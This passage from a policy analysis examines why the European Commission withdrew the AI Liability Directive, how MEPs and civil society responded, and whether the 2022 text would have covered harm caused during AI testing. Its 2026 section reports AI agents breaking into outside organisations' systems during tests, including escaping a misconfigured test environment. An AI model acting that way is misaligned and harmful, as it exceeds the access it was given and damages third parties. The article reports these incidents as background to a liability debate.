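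Three days after the announcement, Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the Commission was scrapping the proposal because it wanted to make Europe more competitive by cutting bureaucracy (Kowatek, *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*). On 9 April, Virkkunen gave the Parliament's legal affairs committee two more reasons (Kroet (2025), *EU Tech Commissioner defends scrapping of AI Liability rules*). The first was that member states would have applied a directive in different ways, whereas a regulation binds all of them equally. The second was that the EU should fully implement the AI Act and simplify its existing digital rules before proposing new ones. The news agency Agence Europe called Virkkunen "evasive" at that hearing in the headline of its report.

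The official reason, that no agreement was foreseeable, is a prediction about what the Parliament and the Council would do. Virkkunen's reasons would have counted against the AILD even if both had been ready to pass it. All of these reasons can be true, but hers suggest that the Commission no longer wanted its own proposal, as well as doubting that it would pass.

The argument about uniformity is fair, and Hacker had recommended a regulation for much the same reason. But it is a reason to replace the AILD with a regulation, and the Commission offered no replacement when it withdrew the proposal. The argument about cutting bureaucracy is weaker, because the AILD set no reporting duties and, as Voss told Kroet, would have applied only once AI had caused harm. Companies would still have faced legal costs under it and might have kept more records as a precaution, so dropping it did save them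 something.

The Commission also did not apply the simplification agenda evenly. CCIA Europe complained in *Tech Welcomes Red Tape Cutting Efforts by EU Commission* (2025) that at least 14 of 45 new initiatives in the same programme would affect the digital economy. The general wish for fewer rules made the AILD a candidate for withdrawal, but someone still had to choose it, and Bertuzzi's report is the best available indication of who did.

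### The Vance speech

The US Vice President, JD Vance, criticised European technology rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February, the day the Commission published its programme. He called for international rules "that foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it", eWeek reported. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive*, he named the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and the EU's data protection law, both of which were already in force.

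The matching dates are poor evidence that the speech caused the withdrawal. Versions of the programme had been leaking for weeks, as the investment magazine IPE noted. The Commission could have added the withdrawal to the programme that day, but there is no evidence that it did. Von der Leyen's promise at the summit to "cut red tape" was in line with a policy the Commission had already adopted.

Virkkunen denied that American pressure had played a part (Digital Watch's *EU denies US influence over AI regulation rollback*). The denial does not settle much, because the Commission would have had reason to issue it even if it were false. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Policy Pivot* pointed out that admitting it had given way would damage the EU's pride and credibility.

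A more plausible version of the theory is that private pressure before the speech, or a general fear of conflict with the new US administration, led to the withdrawal. Frattone thought American opposition may have influenced the decision. But the theory cannot explain the governments' objections, because France had asked for an end to the talks while Joe Biden was still president.

### Did lobbying cause the reversal?

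Voss told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the reason for the Commission's "sudden U-turn" likely lay in "pressure from industry lobbyists". In his view, big technology companies feared being held accountable for the harm their systems caused, and the Commission had given in to them. Voss was drawing an inference and cited no meeting or document. He also had a stake in the dispute, having just lost a file he had worked on for years.

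The timing gives the accusation some support. The industry coalition jointly called for the AILD's withdrawal 13 days before the Commission listed it for withdrawal. If Euractiv was right that the AILD was a late addition to the list, the Commission may well have made the decision after the call. But the dates would also fit if Virkkunen had already decided for her own reasons and the joint statement gave her welcome backing.

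CCIA Europe, one of the signatories, welcomed the withdrawal the next day and said it reflected serious concerns among "industry, multiple Member States, and Members of the European Parliament". A lobby group has reason to advertise its influence to its members and to present its wishes as widely shared, so the statement is weak evidence that industry influenced the decision or that others shared its concerns. CCIA Europe did not get everything it wanted, and it criticised the Commission for dropping the patents regulation on the same day.

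Hahn provided the clearest evidence of direct contact. On 28 January she told IMCO that she had met many stakeholders, and that many of them wanted the proposal withdrawn because they knew of no case that existing law failed to cover (Agence Europe). Her remark shows that lobbyists were making their case to MEPs, but she did not name them, and it does not show who met Virkkunen, McGrath or their staff at the Commission.

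The governments objected at least eight months before the joint call, so the call cannot have caused their objections. But industry had been publishing its own objections since 2022, which gave it ample time to influence national ministries. A few Council comments resemble industry's arguments. Lithuania wrote that allowing disclosure only after someone has sued helps to prevent abuse and "inappropriate access to data", which is close to BusinessEurope's warning about fishing expeditions. Sweden worried about the burden on small firms and about trade secrets. Austria reported that its national stakeholders held conflicting opinions, so at least one government had evidently heard from interested groups.

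Most of the comments, though, seem to come from justice ministries defending their own procedural codes. Finland's lawyers would have known without industry's help that pre-trial disclosure would be new there. Belgium, the Netherlands, Latvia and Poland asked for more help for victims, which was contrary to what industry wanted. Lobbying may have hardened some governments' positions, but it probably did not create the disagreement.

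No meeting record or internal Commission document linking a company to the withdrawal of the AILD has come to light. Research on lobbying in Brussels does not establish such a link either. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, but that figure covers every digital file. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, analysed the campaign around the Digital Omnibus, a later package of changes to digital laws. Several of the companies and associations involved rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*.

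That may be because the Commission has not released the relevant papers. The German Social Democrat MEP Tiemo Wölken asked for documents on the withdrawal of the AILD and the patents regulation, noting that the withdrawal came after a meeting between von der Leyen and Vance in Paris. Wölken told Kroet that the requests had given the Commission a chance to clear up "such rumours", but that it had delayed them. In July 2025 he took the Commission to the EU's General Court to obtain the documents.

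## How did MEPs and civil society respond, and what came of it?

Axel Voss, the MEP in charge of the directive, immediately attacked the withdrawal. He belongs to the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), as does Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, but much of the party disagreed with him. One parliamentary committee recommended rejecting the proposal, and in December 2025 another committee declined to challenge the withdrawal in court. Consumer and digital rights groups asked for a new, stronger law. The dispute resumed in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the Commission again defended its decision.

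### Voss's case for one EU rule

Voss told Kroet that the withdrawal was a "strategic mistake". On LinkedIn he accused the Commission of choosing "a Wild West approach to AI liability that benefits only Big Tech", according to Coulter's *EU scraps proposed AI rules in wake of Paris summit* (2025). Two weeks earlier he had himself been willing to consider dropping the directive, but the consultation that might have settled the question had only just begun.

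He argued first that liability rules, unlike the AI Act, apply only after harm has occurred. Voss's digital policy adviser, Kai Zenner, accepted that companies would probably need insurance. But he said, citing the Commission, that 85% of products and services sold in the EU's internal market were already insured, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons reported in *AI Liability Directive* (2025).

The second part was that one EU rule is simpler than 27 national ones, especially for start-ups and smaller firms. That is a good argument for an EU liability law but a weaker one for the AILD, because it would have kept the 27 national systems and added some common rules on evidence and proof.

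By June 2025 Zenner was arguing for a more ambitious law than the 2022 text. He wanted full harmonisation, possibly through a regulation, and joint and several liability along the AI supply chain, which generally lets a victim claim the whole sum from any one of the companies responsible. He also wanted to ban unfair contract terms so that large technology companies could not pass their risks to smaller customers. None of these measures was in the AILD. Zenner also cited a parliamentary study that estimated the gains from overhauling EU civil liability at up to €498.3 billion by 2030. That is more than 400 times the Commission's highest forecast for the AILD, but it covers a much broader reform.

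### A divided Parliament

The internal market committee (IMCO) at first seemed to side with Voss. On 18 February 2025 its members voted to keep working on AI liability, according to *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025). But they agreed on little in that day's debate. Andreas Schwab, a German member of Voss's group, wanted to concentrate on the AI Act and look again in two years.

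Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had co-led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, argued through a colleague that the directive's common rules would have given companies a level playing field and consumers clarity about their legal position when AI caused harm. He also warned of pressure from industry and from "global allies". The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak said the rules were meant to protect people and smaller firms, not "to bully companies".

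Although the same committee had voted to keep working on the proposal, on 20 May it voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The committee considered a directive "premature and unnecessary" at this stage and asked the legal affairs committee (JURI) to propose rejection, according to the Parliament's running record. Kosma Złotowski, who drafted the opinion, had argued in January that new legislation would harm business and that the EU should first see the full effect of the PLD, Agence Europe reported.

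Sasdelli attributes the rejection to the EPP, the liberal Renew Europe group and the right-wing Patriots for Europe. Złotowski belongs to a fourth group, the European Conservatives and Reformists. JURI did not have to follow the opinion. But these four groups also hold a majority of seats in the full Parliament, so Voss would have had to win over many of their members, most plausibly in his own group.

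Rissanen's *EU drops AI Liability Directive* reports that another EPP member, Aura Salla of Finland, welcomed the withdrawal and considered the directive flawed and unnecessary, but it does not give her reasons. The German liberal Svenja Hahn argued in April that product liability law and national law already gave consumers enough opportunities to file claims (Kroet). But the AILD was mainly meant to help people prove a claim, and being able to file one does little to help someone who cannot obtain the evidence.

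### The open letter of April 2025

On 7 April 2025 six organisations sent Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Michael McGrath the *Open Letter to the European Commission on the announced withdrawal* (BEUC, 2025). They were BEUC, which represents European consumer groups; the free-expression group ARTICLE 19; the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL); the digital rights groups CDT Europe and Enforce; and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

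The signatories conceded that the proposal "could be improved" and did not ask the Commission to keep it. According to the text published by CDT, they wanted preparatory work on new rules to begin immediately, and those rules should "at the very least" include liability that does not depend on fault. This went well beyond the AILD, which would still have required claimants to establish a breach of duty, and was closer to what the Parliament had requested in 2020 for high-risk systems.

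They gave two examples of people who would struggle to win compensation. In the first, an insurance company's AI system discriminates against a consumer. The consumer may see only a refusal or a high price, without knowing how the company reached it or how it treated other applicants. In the second, a risk assessment system leads a public authority to deny someone welfare benefits without justification. That person would have to show that the system, rather than something else in the file, led to the decision.

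The signatories were right that the Product Liability Directive would not help much here, because it has gaps in its coverage of discrimination and of organizations that deploy AI, such as insurers and welfare offices.

However, the main difficulty in both examples is causation, and removing the need to prove fault would not solve it. The insurance customer would no longer have to show that the company breached a duty, but would normally still have to show that the AI system led to the refusal. The AILD would also have required claimants to show this link.

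The AILD's disclosure rules might have been more useful. The AI Act treats some systems that price life and health insurance or decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, so a court could have ordered the company or authority to hand over its records. But the directive would not have covered a welfare decision that an official made after only considering the system's advice. In addition to liability without fault, a new law would therefore need either disclosure rules or a broader presumption of causation, neither of which the letter asked for.

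The signatories also argued that liability law would simplify the rules, since it would replace 27 regimes with one and add no requirements before a product goes on sale. They expected it to increase trust in AI and so encourage people to use it. This is plausible, but they offered no estimate of the effect.

By July the campaign had moved on to protecting laws the EU had already passed. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) mentioned the withdrawal only as background to the threat to the AI Act.

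### Attempts to reverse the decision

Virkkunen appeared before JURI on 9 April, two days after the six organisations wrote to her. Voss told her that liability rules were "needed anyway to create a true digital single market". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, said he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for the withdrawal and that the Commission should have consulted the Parliament and the Council. Hahn and the Spanish conservative Diego Solier supported the Commission (Kroet).

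Voss and Benifei also wrote to Virkkunen, McGrath and von der Leyen, warning that the withdrawal could fragment the law and weaken protection for people harmed by AI. MLex published the letter on the day of the hearing in *AI Liability Directive withdrawal in EU triggers concern over legal gaps* (2025). Voss and Benifei proposed adding an updated directive to the digital simplification package planned for the end of the year, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive*.

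The proposal was shrewd because Virkkunen had said that simplification must come before new rules, and the two MEPs presented liability rules to her as part of that simplification. Lagodinsky took a similar line later that month in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (Lagodinsky, 2025), where he shared the Commission's goal of cutting red tape but doubted that dropping the directive was a good way to do it.

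The Commission did not take up the idea. Instead, the AI part of the package cut back the AI Act and delayed a core part of it, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The delay would also have weakened the AILD had it not been withdrawn, because claims against providers of high-risk systems depended on AI Act duties that would not yet have applied.

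After the Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, the Parliament could still have challenged the withdrawal in the EU's Court of Justice. *EU parliamentary committee to vote on AI liability withdrawal challenge next week* (Bertuzzi, 2025) compared the planned challenge to a similar legal action over the patents regulation, in which the Parliament had a stronger interest because it had already adopted a position.

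On 3 December 2025, JURI voted against a legal challenge to the directive's withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. MLex's *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* reported that an "overwhelming majority" voted against it, with the centre-right solidly opposed. No exact vote count has been found.

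A majority that large probably included some MEPs who had liked the directive. Even winning in court would only have revived a proposal that many governments disliked and IMCO had voted to reject. Tiemo Wölken's separate lawsuit concerned only access to documents and could not bring the directive back.

### AI agents and the 2026 debate

Stanciuc reported that OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that were connected to the internet because of a misconfiguration. The Commission began questioning both companies under the AI Act.

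In the earlier dispute, the AILD's supporters had mostly talked about consumers and people facing discrimination, but the victims of these incidents included organisations whose systems had been entered by someone else's AI, which was not yet on sale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that Voss, Benifei, van Sparrentak and other MEPs saw gaps in the protection of people and European businesses from such experiments. At a summit in Dublin that October, by contrast, Virkkunen repeatedly said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents, according to Jahangir.

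MEPs also called for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission (E-10-2026-003743), according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). No written answer has been found, but the Commission responded to the demand in a plenary debate in Strasbourg on 22 October. The debate was officially about global AI governance, but much of it concerned rules the Commission had already dropped.

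Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Social Democrat, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" US President Donald Trump. She wanted a liability act that covered the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc). She also compared AI companies to the maker of a phone charger, who would be liable if it exploded in someone's home.

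The comparison fits some harms, but it also supports the argument that the AILD was unnecessary. An exploding charger is a standard case for product liability law, and the revised PLD treats software the same way, so the charger's owner would not need the AILD. The comparison works less well for a rejected job applicant or a hacked company, because the PLD would not normally help either of them.

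Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who had co-led the Parliament's work on the AI package, said Greens and Socialists seemed to be living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook and that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Lagodinsky replied that agents escaping from their test environments were a reason to strengthen safeguards (Soares).

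The AI Act is a poor substitute for liability rules, though Kokalari's concern about competitiveness deserves an answer. As Benifei had pointed out in his interview with Jahangir, the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. However large the fine, a hacked company would still have to pay for its own repairs.

Voss again departed from his EPP colleagues' position. He now proposed liability requirements as one part of a much larger plan for controlling advanced AI. The plan called for an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems go on sale and notification of incidents.

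Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, said on the Commission's behalf that it had supported the directive but that there was "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". He added that the Parliament and the Council had not agreed and were not expected to do so soon, and that the AI Act and the PLD already covered some aspects of liability.

The governments' comments from 2024 support what Síkela said about the Council, but his account omits the competitiveness argument that Virkkunen had made in 2025. It is also misleading to say that the Parliament and the Council failed to agree, since they had never begun negotiating.

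### Would the 2022 text have covered harm during testing?

Even if the Commission had kept the directive, it could not have applied to the incidents of 2026, because it covered only damage that occurred after the deadline for implementation. On Voss's timetable, the Parliament would not have voted until February 2026, and talks with the Council and national implementation would still have followed.

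If the 2022 text had been in force and an AI agent under test had broken into a company's servers in a member state whose law governed the claim, the company could in principle have relied on the directive. It covered damage to companies as well as individuals, and it was not limited to products on the market.

The directive would have given the company little help in obtaining evidence. Article 3 let courts order disclosure only for high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model that its developer is testing for hacking ability would not normally be one. The company would have had to seek the agent's logs through national procedure or rely on what the developer chose to reveal.

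It would also have had to prove the developer's fault. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is debatable whether an accidental internet connection turns a simulation into a real-world test. It would be safer to rely on a general duty of care in national law and argue that the developer carelessly left the test environment connected.

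The court could then have presumed that this carelessness led to the break-in. Because the system was not high-risk, however, the presumption would have applied only if the link was excessively difficult to prove. In this example the link is fairly easy to prove, since the agent could not have reached the servers without the connection. The presumption would be more useful if the alleged fault lay in how the developer had trained the model. Even then, national law would decide whether the company could recover the cost of its investigation or its lost business.

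The 2022 text would thus have covered some harm during testing, but it would have done little to make claims easier. Bringing it back, as Agius Saliba wanted, would not give van Sparrentak the act she asked for. Her proposal has at least some support in the industry. According to Politico reporting cited by Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

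### The Commission's plans for 2027

The European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2027* on 4 November 2026, less than two weeks after the debate. The opening paragraph lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents autonomously hacking other systems" alongside Russian attacks, energy prices and wildfires. But the chapter on competitiveness, which sets out plans for industrial AI and further simplification of digital rules, does not mention liability. The Commission also proposed to withdraw more legislation that had failed to win enough support in the Parliament and the Council.

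Six days later Renew Europe publicised a seminar on chatbots and children in *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (Renew Europe, 2026). Hahn, a member of the group, had considered existing law sufficient. The revised PLD may partly answer the title's question, because it covers medically recognised psychological harm. A family would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the child's illness, though a court could presume either in difficult cases.
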